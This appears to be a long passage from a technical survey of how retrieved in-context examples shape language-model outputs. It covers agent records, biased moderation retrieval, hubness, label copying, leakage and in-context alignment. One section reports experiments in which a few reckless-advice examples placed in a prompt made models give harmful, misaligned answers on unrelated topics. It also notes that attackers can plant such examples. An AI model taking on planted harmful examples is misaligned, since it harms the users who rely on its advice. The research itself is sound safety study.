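### Whole records and short excerpts for agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for instance by calling software and reading the results. A useful example for an agent records a whole task, with the reasoning, action and result at each step. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, tested such examples on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks, such as sending emails and making payments, in nine simulated apps.

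They built the bank automatically. GPT-4o attempted each training task, a program checked the outcome, and the bank kept the successful records. On later attempts, the agent could use these records as examples for the tasks it had failed. This produced records for 141 tasks. For each new task, the retriever compared the task descriptions and put one or two whole records in the prompt. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 168 test tasks, which consist of 56 scenarios with three versions each:

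| Records in the prompt | Tasks solved (%) | Scenarios with all versions solved (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One written by hand, the same for every task | 50.6 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| One random | 58.9 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| One most similar | 64.0 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| Two random | 58.9 | 33.9 | 13.8 |
| Two most similar | 63.7 | 44.6 | 12.6 |
| Two chosen together for coverage (Set-BSR) | 65.8 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

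Most of the gain came from showing any record at all. Choosing that record by similarity rather than at random added about five points, and adding a second record made little difference to the number of tasks solved. Choosing two records together improved consistency more, raising the share of scenarios solved in all three versions from 44.6% to 53.6%, a difference of about five scenarios.

Whole records use many tokens because the agent resends its prompt to the model at every step. Each extra record added around 100,000 tokens per task, and using two records instead of one raised average token use by 40%. These figures count every token equally, but in practice caching could reduce the cost considerably, since the records stay at the start of the prompt throughout a task.

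Short excerpts mostly avoid this problem. After each step, the system compares the agent's latest reasoning with the reasoning in the stored records. It adds up to two close matches, each with the step that followed, to the end of the prompt and removes them after one step. This keeps the excerpts recent and leaves the text before them unchanged.

The excerpts generally helped and cost very little, but whole records helped more. When an agent already had two well-chosen records, adding excerpts left its score at 65.8% on the standard test and lowered it from 38.7% to 38.2% on a harder test with unfamiliar apps. Excerpts are therefore most useful when a whole record is too long or too expensive to include.

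## How skewed retrieval changes the model's answers

Retrieval can bias a model's answers in two steps. First, the retriever returns a skewed set of examples, in which one label or one kind of text appears more often than is useful. Then the model bases its answer on those examples instead of on the query. These steps have different causes and need different remedies. A better encoder won't stop a model from copying labels, and a model that copies less still receives poor examples.

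### A moderation bank and one dialect

Suppose a website uses retrieved examples to decide which posts break its rules, much as *Seeing the Unseen* does for illicit promotion. Moderators have labelled 10% of the posts in its bank as violations, but for new posts in one dialect, 60% of the nearest neighbours carry that label. This can happen if the encoder places posts in the dialect close together and most of those in the bank came from user complaints. Moderators may also have mistaken harmless expressions for abuse. New posts in the dialect may break the rules no more often than any others.

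If each of the k = 5 examples has a probability p of being a violation, independently of the others, the chance that most of them are violations is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| | Random examples (p = 0.1) | Retrieved examples (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| No violations among the five | 59% | 1% |
| Three or more violations | 0.9% | 68% |
| Five violations | 0.001% | 8% |

A model that always gave the majority label among its retrieved examples would flag 68% of the posts in the dialect, regardless of their content. Retrieving more examples doesn't help, because the chance that most of them are violations rises to 79% at k = 15. Random selection has the opposite problem, since 59% of its prompts contain no violations.

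Treating the draws as independent is a simplification, because a post's neighbours resemble one another and often share a label. If all five always had the same label, the chance of a violation majority would be 60% instead of 68%, but every such majority would be unanimous.

Whether the model should follow these labels depends on where the 60% comes from. If posts in the dialect really broke the rules that often, their neighbours' labels would be useful evidence, just as similar bank messages usually share an intent. If the figure comes from how moderators collected or labelled posts, retrieval carries their mistakes into new decisions. The similarity scores are the same in both cases, so someone has to check the labels to tell which one applies.

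### Hubs

The geometry of the embeddings can skew retrieval even when every label is right. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points tend to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call this hubness and the popular points hubs. To measure it in an example bank, count the queries for which the system retrieves example **x**:

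N_k(**x**) = number of queries that have **x** among their k nearest examples.

With Q queries and n examples, the average count is μ = Qk/n. The skewness of the counts is

average of (N_k − μ)³ / σ³,

where σ is their standard deviation. It is zero when the counts spread evenly around the average and large when a few examples have very high counts. Suppose the shop's system answers ten queries with k = 2 and retrieves its five stored messages 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 times. The average is 4, the standard deviation is 3.16 and the skewness is 36 / 31.6 = 1.14. The most popular message appears in every prompt, even for customers who can't log in.

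Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points and found the five nearest neighbours of each. The skewness was 0.12 with 3 dimensions, 1.54 with 20 and 5.45 with 100. In 50 real datasets, skewness also tended to rise with the number of dimensions, but less sharply, because real data often vary in few independent directions. One dataset with 216 features had an estimated intrinsic dimension of only 8.5 and a skewness of 0.83. An encoder with 768 entries per embedding may therefore produce fewer hubs than random points with 768 dimensions would.

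Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. For embeddings of length one, the average similarity of an example **x** to the queries is **x** · **m**, where **m** is the average query embedding. Unless **m** is zero, examples that point in its direction have an advantage on every query. In many dimensions, even a small advantage can decide which examples the system retrieves, because the leading candidates have similar scores. It hardly matters in few dimensions, where most queries have much closer neighbours.

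Embeddings from a text encoder often share a strong common direction. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that random pairs of online comments had an average cosine of 0.111 with the mpnet encoder and 0.520 with BGE. The norm of the average embedding is the square root of this, about 0.33 with mpnet and 0.72 with BGE. With BGE, longer comments also lay closer to the common direction (a correlation of 0.60 with log text length), so long texts could become hubs. Subtracting the average embedding takes almost no compute, but in tests with DeBERTa, similarity still depended on text length afterwards.

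*MINER* (2026) measured hubs in a search that retrieved the top 10 of 3,248 images for each of 8,231 queries. If every image appeared equally often, each would appear about 25 times. The most popular one appeared 212 times, and 1.6% of the images never appeared. In an example bank, a mislabelled hub like this would affect far more answers than a typical mislabelled example.

The study reduced hubness with a correction called CSLS (cross-domain similarity local scaling), which lowers the scores of items that are close to many queries. In its usual form, the score is

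2 cos(**q**, **x**) − r(**q**) − r(**x**),

where r(**x**) is the average similarity between **x** and the queries nearest to it, and r(**q**) is the same for the query and its nearest items. Only r(**x**) affects the ranking for a given query. Suppose a hub has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and r = 0.75, while a more specific example has a similarity of 0.75 and r = 0.55. Ignoring r(**q**), they score 0.85 and 0.95, so the specific example now ranks first.

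The correction in *MINER* lowered skewness from 2.35 to 1.80 and the share of images never retrieved to 0.4%, but the most popular image still appeared 182 times. The method requires a sample of typical queries, and the developer has to update r(**x**) as the queries change. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that another correction worked well only with one setting precisely tuned.

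The number of examples that are never retrieved needs to be compared with the number expected by chance. *HypRAG* (2026) tested 100,000 passages with 6,980 queries and k = 10. That gives only 69,800 retrievals, so even random retrieval would leave about half of the passages unused.

### Short, literal and machine-written texts

Training can also make an encoder score texts higher for features that have little to do with usefulness. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of texts that differed in one feature and compared their scores on 250 questions per test. The retrievers scored a sentence containing the answer higher when it stood alone than when other material followed it. They also gave higher scores to texts that used exactly the same form of a name as the question, repeated the name or placed the answer near the beginning.

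In the hardest test, these preferences favoured a text that repeated the name from the question but left out the answer. The other text contained the answer among eight sentences about something else. All eight retrievers nearly always scored the wrong text higher. The best, ReasonIR-8B, scored the text with the answer higher in only 8.0% of pairs, and Contriever did so in 0.4%. The test is deliberately extreme, since most of the second text was irrelevant, but long worked examples can have a similar problem when the useful step takes up one line.

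The preference for short texts and the finding that longer comments lie closer to the common direction may both hold, because the two studies measured different things. Fayyaz and colleagues added unrelated material to a text that already matched a specific question, which weakened the match. The study of comments compared texts with the average of the whole collection. A long example could therefore be fairly similar to every query and still rank below a short text that matches one query closely.

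A bank may also mix examples written by people with examples written by a language model, and some encoders favour the machine-written ones. Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced this finding from Dai and colleagues and traced it to training in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. They searched collections that contained a human-written and a machine-written version of every passage, scored retrieval of each version separately, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the two scores' average. Before training on labelled searches, Contriever favoured human text by 19.9% on a set of scientific claims. After training on MS MARCO, a large collection of searches with relevant passages marked, it favoured machine-written text by 25.5%.

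Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and found the same pattern more widely. The five retrievers trained mainly on labelled searches favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though not always significantly. General-purpose encoders varied. GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12.

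Huang and colleagues argue that encoders learn a shortcut. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable to a language model and to use slightly more specific words, as machine-written passages do. These two features explain little of the scores by themselves. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, the correlation between predictability and score was at most 0.033, and Xion and Nejdl also found that perplexity explains the scores poorly. The shortcut may involve other features that the two studies didn't measure.

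Huang and colleagues tested two remedies, and both reduced the bias. The first balances such features when choosing negative examples for training, which requires retraining the encoder. The second removes the part of each embedding that lies along the biased direction. This needs no retraining, but the developer has to estimate the direction and apply the change to the whole bank.

This preference matters for the website if its team uses a language model to write most violation examples because real ones are scarce. An encoder that favours machine-written text would then retrieve violations too often for posts in every dialect. If the same model also wrote some of the allowed posts, writing style would predict the label less well.

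### The copying effect

Retrieval also changes how much weight the model gives to each label. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) found in *Z-ICL* that models tend to answer with the label of an example that is very similar to the query. They call this the copying effect. In one of their cases, the query is a review of a music player that ends "it's not worth the price". The prompt contains "This player is not worth any price" with the wrong label, "great", and the model answers "great".

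To measure the effect, they placed the query itself among the examples, with either the right label or the wrong one. This table shows how often the model's answer matched that label on a set of customer reviews:

| Label attached to the query's copy | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

With 16 random, correctly labelled examples, GPT-J chose the wrong label for 15.6% of these reviews. Including a mislabelled copy of the query in the prompt raised that to 74%. The rates may be lower in ordinary systems, because the models in this experiment scored how likely the review's text was to follow each label. A prompt that already contains the same label and text together probably makes copying especially easy.

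The result seems to contradict the finding of Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, that correct labels often matter little. They tested 12 combinations of model and scoring method on up to 26 datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the labels with random ones usually lowered performance by no more than 5 points, and by 2.6 on average for classification. The examples still helped because they showed the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

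Both findings can be true because Min and colleagues drew their examples at random. No example was likely to be especially close to the query, and random labels don't consistently favour one answer. On three datasets, Lyu and colleagues found that random labels did little harm when the examples were chosen at random but considerable harm when they were the query's nearest neighbours. A few wrong labels in a bank may therefore be almost harmless under random selection, but retrieval selects each mislabelled example for the queries where it is most likely to mislead the model.

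Lyu and colleagues needed to reduce copying because they were building examples from unlabelled text with random labels. They replaced each retrieved sentence with the one next to it in the original document, which is usually on the same subject but less similar to the query. They also labelled the examples with synonyms of the allowed answers, such as "good" for "great". On six datasets, these changes raised GPT-J's average from 58.5% to 65.8%, close to the 67.9% it reached with randomly chosen examples and correct labels.

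These remedies are less attractive when the bank's labels are mostly right. Copying them then helps more often than it hurts, so weakening the copying loses some of the benefit of retrieval. A bank of separate posts also has no neighbouring sentences to use. It is better to start by correcting the labels of the examples retrieved most often.

### Frequent and recent labels

A model can favour the most common label among its examples even when none of them is very close to the query. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Calibrate Before Use*, using a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and four film reviews per prompt. But recency bias, the tendency to repeat labels that appear near the end of the prompt, could outweigh this preference. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive.

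The same bias affected factual questions. With four examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated an answer from the prompt, while only 24.7% of the correct answers did.

Zhao and colleagues correct for this with contextual calibration. They replace the query with an input that contains no information, such as "N/A", and record the probability p₀(y) that the model gives to each label y. They then divide the probabilities for the real query by these values:

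adjusted score(y) = p(y) / p₀(y).

In one prompt, the model assigned "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. To correct for this bias, each label's probability for a real review is divided by that label's probability for "N/A". If a review gets 60% positive and 40% negative, the adjusted scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to negative. This method raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 points.

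Calibration requires access to the model's probabilities, so it can't be used with a service that returns only text. It must also re-estimate the bias for each new set of examples. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that doing this for every query can take too much computation, while ignoring the differences between sets can lower accuracy. Prefix caching should reduce the computation, because the calibration runs for each set differ only in the short input after the examples.

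With retrieved examples, calibration can also remove useful evidence. The shop's prompt with k = 2 contains only Delivery examples, because the query is about a delivery. The model would probably label "N/A" as Delivery too, and dividing by that high probability would lower the correct answer's score relative to the other labels. A developer should test calibration both on queries whose neighbours have the right label and on queries whose neighbours have the wrong one.

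### Sets with only one label

Examples that all have the same label can reduce accuracy much more than an uneven mix of labels. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six models with up to 8 billion weights on simple tasks such as deciding whether a description fits a dog or a cat. When all eight examples shared a label that was wrong for the query, accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with between 51% and 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight examples had the wrong label, but 0% when all eight did.

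The models seemed to choose answers only from the labels in the prompt. When the examples had nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", four models gave the correct word a probability below 0.2%. Calibration still left a 40-point gap between one-label and balanced example sets.

These were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Liu found that instruction-tuned models had the same problem with raw text prompts, but the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points for one of them. The moderation prompt could also name both labels in its instructions, though these experiments don't show how much that would help. For the website, 8% of the retrieved sets in the dialect contain only violations, and 59% of random sets contain no violations. Including at least one example of each label in every prompt would prevent both problems.

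### Balancing the labels

The effect of an imbalance in the example labels can depend on which label is more common. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge another model's answers to questions about videos. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and replied "Yes" or "No". The researchers changed the judge's four examples but kept the answers the same. Two people also assessed 200 answers from each dataset, and a language model settled their disagreements.

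| "Yes" examples out of four | Accepted on NExT-QA (%) | Accepted on MSVD-QA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Two (two different sets) | 55.5 and 55.0 | 61.5 and 66.0 |
| Three | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Human assessment | 56.5 | 63.5 |

Three "Yes" examples made the judge far too lenient, but three "No" examples didn't make it too strict. With three "Yes" examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers on NExT-QA and wrongly rejected only 7. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already tended to answer "Yes", so the "Yes" examples reinforced that tendency while the "No" examples worked against it.

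The size of the jump is uncertain because only one set had three "Yes" examples, and that set also had a different mix of question types. In tests with a single example, acceptance rates were again higher when its label was "Yes", by 5 to 7 points. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) also found that the label of a single example affected most of the models it tested, but not Mistral, when they judged whether one sentence follows from another.

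A moderation model may instead lean toward "violation", as the Class-RAG classifier did. New labels made that classifier stricter far more easily than they made it more lenient. If the website's model leans the same way, the many violations retrieved for the dialect would push it further toward "violation".

The simplest way to balance a retrieved set is to search each label separately, as Class-RAG does. If the website retrieved the two nearest allowed posts and the two nearest violations, every post in the dialect would get equal numbers of each. However, the examples would be somewhat less similar to the post, and the model would lose any real information in the neighbours' labels. Balancing all 77 intents in BANKING77 would take at least 77 examples, so a developer would have to limit balancing to the few most plausible labels.

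Even when a prompt has equal numbers of examples for each label, the model may learn the wrong pattern if the examples also differ in another way. Suppose the bank has almost no allowed posts in the dialect. The two violations in the prompt will be in the dialect and the two allowed posts won't, so the model may learn that the dialect marks a violation. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar error, in which models learn to associate labels with the length of the input. To prevent the dialect error, the website has to collect allowed posts in the dialect and have people who know it check the labels.

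*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which produce text by filling in masked words, can collapse onto one label even when the examples are perfectly balanced.

### Which models copy

Copying a similar example and applying the rule behind it often give the same answer, so ordinary accuracy scores can't separate them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which the answers differ. In the prompt, the made-up word ending "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt also includes the example "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the query is "big many wug". Applying the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

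Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rules. A developer who changes the answering model should therefore test for copying again, for instance by shuffling the labels of the retrieved examples.

Suppressing copying may not be enough to produce correct answers. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model to attend less to the closest ending, it still never produced the correct form. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, had more success with simpler tasks, such as forming plurals. Most errors that three small models made on these tasks repeated an answer from the prompt, and disabling the units that contributed most to copying improved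 results. The models could probably already form plurals, whereas Yang and colleagues' task required building a new combination. Disabling units also requires access to the model's weights, which rules it out for most commercial models.

### Training with similar and dissimilar examples

A team that can fine-tune its model can train it to use retrieved examples more selectively. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four models on prompts containing examples and varied how they chose the examples. The tasks were translation, database queries and turning requests into formal commands.

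Models trained only with random examples gained little from a very similar example when one appeared later. When the examples were highly similar, these models did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. In most settings, models trained only with similar examples did worse on queries without close neighbours, and they were somewhat more likely to copy from the prompt regardless of relevance.

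Mixing the two kinds worked best overall. For each training case, the method picks one of these prompts at random:

- All the examples are random.
- All the examples are among the most similar to the case.
- One example is chosen with a preference for similarity, and the rest are random.

In some prompts of the first two kinds, it also replaces one example with a paraphrase of the training case and its correct output. The contrast between relevant and irrelevant examples encourages the model to compare each one with the query. The resulting models were among the best at every level of similarity. Performance changed little when the share of prompts with similar examples and the share with paraphrases were each set between 0.1 and 0.5.

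To test for blind copying, the researchers put a paraphrase of the query among random examples and shuffled the outputs so that none matched its input. They treated repeating the output paired with the paraphrase as a proper use of similarity, and repeating any other output as blind copying. The mixed training reduced blind copying, but a model that passes this test can still follow a wrong label on the nearest example. The training would therefore not protect the website if its moderators had marked a harmless post as a violation.

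The method also requires fine-tuning and a second model to write the paraphrases. Malu and colleagues used at most five examples per prompt and did not test classification, so the method's effect on a moderation system is unknown.

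## What the model picks up from examples beyond the task

A model can learn much more from an example than its label. Suppose the shop now has the model draft replies to customers, with past replies as examples. Besides an answer, each reply has a topic, a tone and a length. It also reflects assumptions about the customer and implies something about its writer's character.

The bank holds 400 replies, and one curt agent wrote all 40 of those about refunds. A typical one reads, "Send a photo of the fault. No photo, no refund." The replies on other subjects are friendly, such as "Sorry about the wait! Your parcel should reach you tomorrow." When a customer asks about a refund, similarity search with k = 5 retrieves five of the curt agent's replies, and the model will probably write a short, cold answer that treats the customer as a possible cheat. If the examples were chosen at random, fewer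 than 1% of prompts would contain three or more of that agent's replies.

The retriever is working as intended. It compares the customers' questions, so the tone of the replies doesn't affect the ranking. The problem is that topic and tone are linked in the bank. Only 10% of all replies are curt, but every refund reply is, so retrieval by topic fills a refund prompt with curt examples, though the refund rules in them may be correct. Choosing a more varied set hardly helps, because the same agent wrote all the refund replies. The shop needs refund replies from other agents, or an editor to rewrite the existing ones in its usual tone.

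### Style in retrieved examples

Translation provides direct evidence that models take style from retrieved examples. In *Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) translated German legal, medical and Koranic texts into English. For each sentence, BM25 retrieved three examples from a bank of past translations in the same field. In the experiment that tried to explain why these examples helped, they raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's COMET score by 2.9 points on law and 2.0 on medicine.

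Li and colleagues then tested two reduced versions of the retrieved examples. The first listed only the specialist terms with their translations, which gained 0.8 points on law and 0.5 on medicine. The second masked those terms and kept the rest of each sentence pair, which accounted for nearly all of the remaining gain. They attribute about 65% of the benefit to style.

"Style" here means everything except terminology. Legal texts tend to repeat whole clauses, so the masked examples may also have supplied wording to reuse. Close matches mattered on law, where six fixed legal examples raised Gemini's score by only 0.6 points. Following the examples' style helped in this test because the reference translations came from the same publications as the examples, but the shop's model would follow the curt agent's style just as readily.

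Models also pick up the length of the examples, even when this doesn't improve their results. *LittleLearner* (2026) tested a language model trained on controlled school material, giving it the same maths questions as examples but with worked solutions in different styles. Terse equations averaged 99 characters and prose explanations 374. The model adjusted the length of its answers to match, but only the prose examples led to better results than no examples. None of the styles enabled it to solve problems beyond the school level of its training.

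### Semantic leakage

Models also pick up associations from material that is irrelevant to the answer. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues call this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). They wrote 109 prompts that each contained an irrelevant concept, such as a colour, an animal or an occupation, and paired each with a control prompt that omitted the concept. They ran the prompts on 13 GPT and Llama models, usually ten times at each of four randomness settings.

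For each pair, they measured which answer was closer in meaning to the concept. The pair scores 1 if the answer to the prompt with the concept is closer, 0 if the control answer is closer and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score, so a model without leakage would score about 50%. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, and with cosine similarity using each of two sentence encoders.

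| Leak-Rate (%) | BERTScore | Sentence-BERT | OpenAI encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 65.9 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 78.1 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.3 | 71.2 | 77.3 |

All 13 models scored above 50% on every measure, and instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than the base models. The rates don't give the share of answers that leaked. If a share s leaked and the rest were equally likely to fall on either side, the Leak-Rate would be s + (1 − s)/2, so GPT-4o's 76.9% would correspond to leakage in 54% of answers. Two people who didn't know the study's purpose gave the larger instruction-tuned Llama an average Leak-Rate of 66.7%, which would correspond to leakage in 33% of answers.

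Gonen and colleagues chose concepts with strong associations, so leakage is probably rarer in ordinary prompts. Some of it may also be a reasonable reading of an odd request, since a person who sees "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" might assume that the two sentences are related. That explanation is less convincing for their recipe test, in which a model asked for something to cook in a blue pan suggested blueberry pancakes.

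### Expression leakage

Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, tested whether emotional tone leaks in the same way. They wrote 60 short openings, such as "Her passion is", and made 180 prompts by placing a positive, a neutral and a negative sentence before each in turn. The negative sentence for that example was "I lost my keys on the way here." They also generated 600 prompts automatically from web text. A sentiment classifier trained on tweets scored the first sentence of each answer. An answer counted as leakage if it scored higher for the added sentence's sentiment than the answer to the opening alone did.

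The 12 models tested, from the Llama and Qwen families, had 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They leaked in 65–77% of the positive and negative cases in the handwritten set and 61–82% in the automatic one, where 50% would mean no leakage. Negative sentences generally leaked more than positive ones. Given "The painting reveals", a small Llama model described a hidden world of ancient civilizations. When the prompt first mentioned an angry phone call, the model described a dark secret about a husband's past.

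These rates may overstate how closely the models match the added tone. Adding any sentence could make the answer less neutral, which would raise both its positive and its negative scores. Comparing the emotional sentences with the neutral ones, instead of with the bare opening, would have separated the effect of tone from the effect of adding a sentence.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no consistent difference. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it lowered leakage from 65% to 60% on the handwritten prompts and raised it from 66% to 70% on the automatic ones. The paper's results don't support the claim in its introduction that such instructions are a remedy.

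Neither leakage study used retrieved examples. Both added a single sentence to the text the model had to complete, whereas a retrieved example is a separate case with its own output. That separation could reduce leakage. But leakage could also increase, because examples encourage the model to continue their pattern and all k of them may share the same trait. Irrelevant details and tone in retrieved examples can probably affect an answer, but we can't predict how often from the rates in these studies.

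### When a few bad examples affect other subjects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as reckless financial advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, credit Afonin and colleagues with showing that bad examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any change to the weights. Afonin and colleagues explain this effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and they found that telling a model to prioritise the context made the misalignment worse.

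Liu and colleagues tested whether the harmful text alone was enough. They put the same eight answers, which contained reckless advice about money or extreme sports, in the prompt either as question-and-answer examples followed by a new question for the model or as excerpts from documents. For each subject, they tested ten different sets of eight answers, with 64 questions per set. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the results and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

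| Misaligned answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | As examples | As documents |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, all 64 questions | 30.6 | 0.6 |
| Financial advice, 35 unrelated questions | 28.6 | 1.1 |
| Sports advice, all 64 questions | 32.3 | 0.8 |
| Sports advice, 35 unrelated questions | 31.4 | 1.4 |

None of the 35 unrelated questions involved money, danger, health or crime. The same pattern appeared with a separate set of questions, one of them about feeling isolated after a move abroad. After the bad examples, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, but after the same advice in documents, it suggested learning a few phrases of the language. People who judged a sample of answers from the main test without knowing which condition each came from found rates close to those in the table, such as 31.3% with the financial examples and none with the documents.

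In a further test, the researchers kept one set of financial answers and varied only its presentation:

| How the advice appeared | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Examples to continue | 37.5 |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers presented as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of the assistant's earlier answers | 3.9 |
| The same log, with a request to continue its style | 52.3 |
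| Documents, with a request to continue their style | 68.0 |

Safe documents with the same request produced no misaligned answers. The effect therefore needed both bad content and an invitation to continue it.

Misalignment also appeared after very few examples. With the financial advice, 40.6% of Gemini's coherent answers were misaligned after two examples and 39.7% after eight, but only 9.4% after 32 and 7.8% after 64, as the model refused more often. These figures come from a single set of examples, so the choice of examples may explain some of the decline. The effect was strongest with two to eight examples, the number many retrieval systems use.

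The results varied greatly between models. Financial examples made 10.9% of Grok 4.1's answers misaligned and 1.6% of Kimi K2.5's. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but the researchers collected only 32 answers per condition from these three, so the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect, even with 128 examples.

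Liu and colleagues also tested retrieval with Gemini, drawing eight documents per query from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of answers to financial questions and 2.6% of answers to sports questions were unsafe. When the instruction was to follow the documents' behaviour, the figures were 18.8% and 54.5%. The behaviour spread much less to other subjects. With the financial documents, 4.5% of coherent answers to the broad questions were misaligned, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One likely reason is that only 26% of the retrieved financial documents were harmful.

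Presenting retrieved material as evidence protects the model, but an example is useful because the model continues its pattern. A developer could put facts such as refund rules in a document and limit the examples to replies whose conduct a person has checked. People can also plant bad examples deliberately, so a team should control who can add to its bank. For the shop, the most likely harm is still a curt answer about refunds. The advice in these experiments was much worse than rudeness, and they don't show that rudeness would spread to answers about deliveries.

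### Examples that turn an untuned model into an assistant

The same tendency can be used deliberately. A base model, which has had no instruction training, may respond to a question by listing more questions. In *In-Context Alignment*, Han (2023) made such models act as assistants by retrieving examples of an assistant responding to users.

The bank contained 9,716 user requests, each with a reply from GPT-3.5. Han used these replies, rather than the dataset's own, partly to get a more consistent style. For each new request, the Contriever encoder found the most similar stored requests. The prompt included as many of these as fitted into 3,000 tokens, with the most similar last. GPT-4 then compared the answers to 300 test requests with those of text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model.

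| Model | Examples in the prompt (average) | Wins against text-davinci-003 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0 | 11.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 10.8 random | 62.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 9.4 retrieved | 78.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, official chat version | 0 | 84.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 9.4 retrieved | 88.5 |

Random examples produced about three-quarters of the 13B model's gain, so most of the benefit came from seeing any examples of how an assistant behaves. Retrieval added another 15.5 points.

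One of Han's cases suggests that retrieval by topic can also affect whether a model refuses. A user asked for a brutal insult full of swearing. The two closest stored requests were for a dirty joke and for help with putting a curse on someone, and GPT-3.5 had refused both. The next three asked the model to act as a cat, invent a character and imitate a computer terminal, and GPT-3.5 had answered them normally. Given these five examples, both sizes of Llama sometimes refused and sometimes insulted the user. Han suspects that the mixed examples caused the inconsistency, though no experiment tested this by changing the examples.

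Later work found that prompting with examples fell short of tuning. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL, a prompt that gives the same rules and three carefully written examples for every request. On MT-Bench, which scores two-message conversations out of 10, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.13 with URIAL, while the official tuned version scored 8.00. The GPT-4 base model scored 6.50, compared with 8.99 for the tuned GPT-4. Adding more good examples helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

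Some of URIAL's apparent success came from the decoding settings. With the same settings and no examples, the Mistral 7B base model scored 6.61 on the benchmark, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

Zhao and colleagues also separated the content of the examples from their style. These are Mistral's scores for the first message:

| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 |
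| Answers without the questions | 6.94 |
| Questions with answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 |
| Questions with answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 |

Answers alone worked almost as well as complete examples, so for this model the style of the answers mattered more than their link to the questions. Answers in an unsuitable style gave far worse results than no examples. Random labels did little harm in Min and colleagues' classification tests, but labels have almost no style that could be unsuitable.

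Even the number of messages in an example affects the model's scores. URIAL's examples each end after one reply, and scores for the second message were much lower than for the first. Extending the examples to two replies raised Llama's second-message score from 5.31 to 6.44.

According to *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024), the examples contribute more than the prompt's format or general instructions, and large base models with examples can surpass fine-tuned models of the same size. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) proposes using the examples only while the model writes the beginning of its answer, then guiding the rest with a vector derived from them.

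### When outputs become examples

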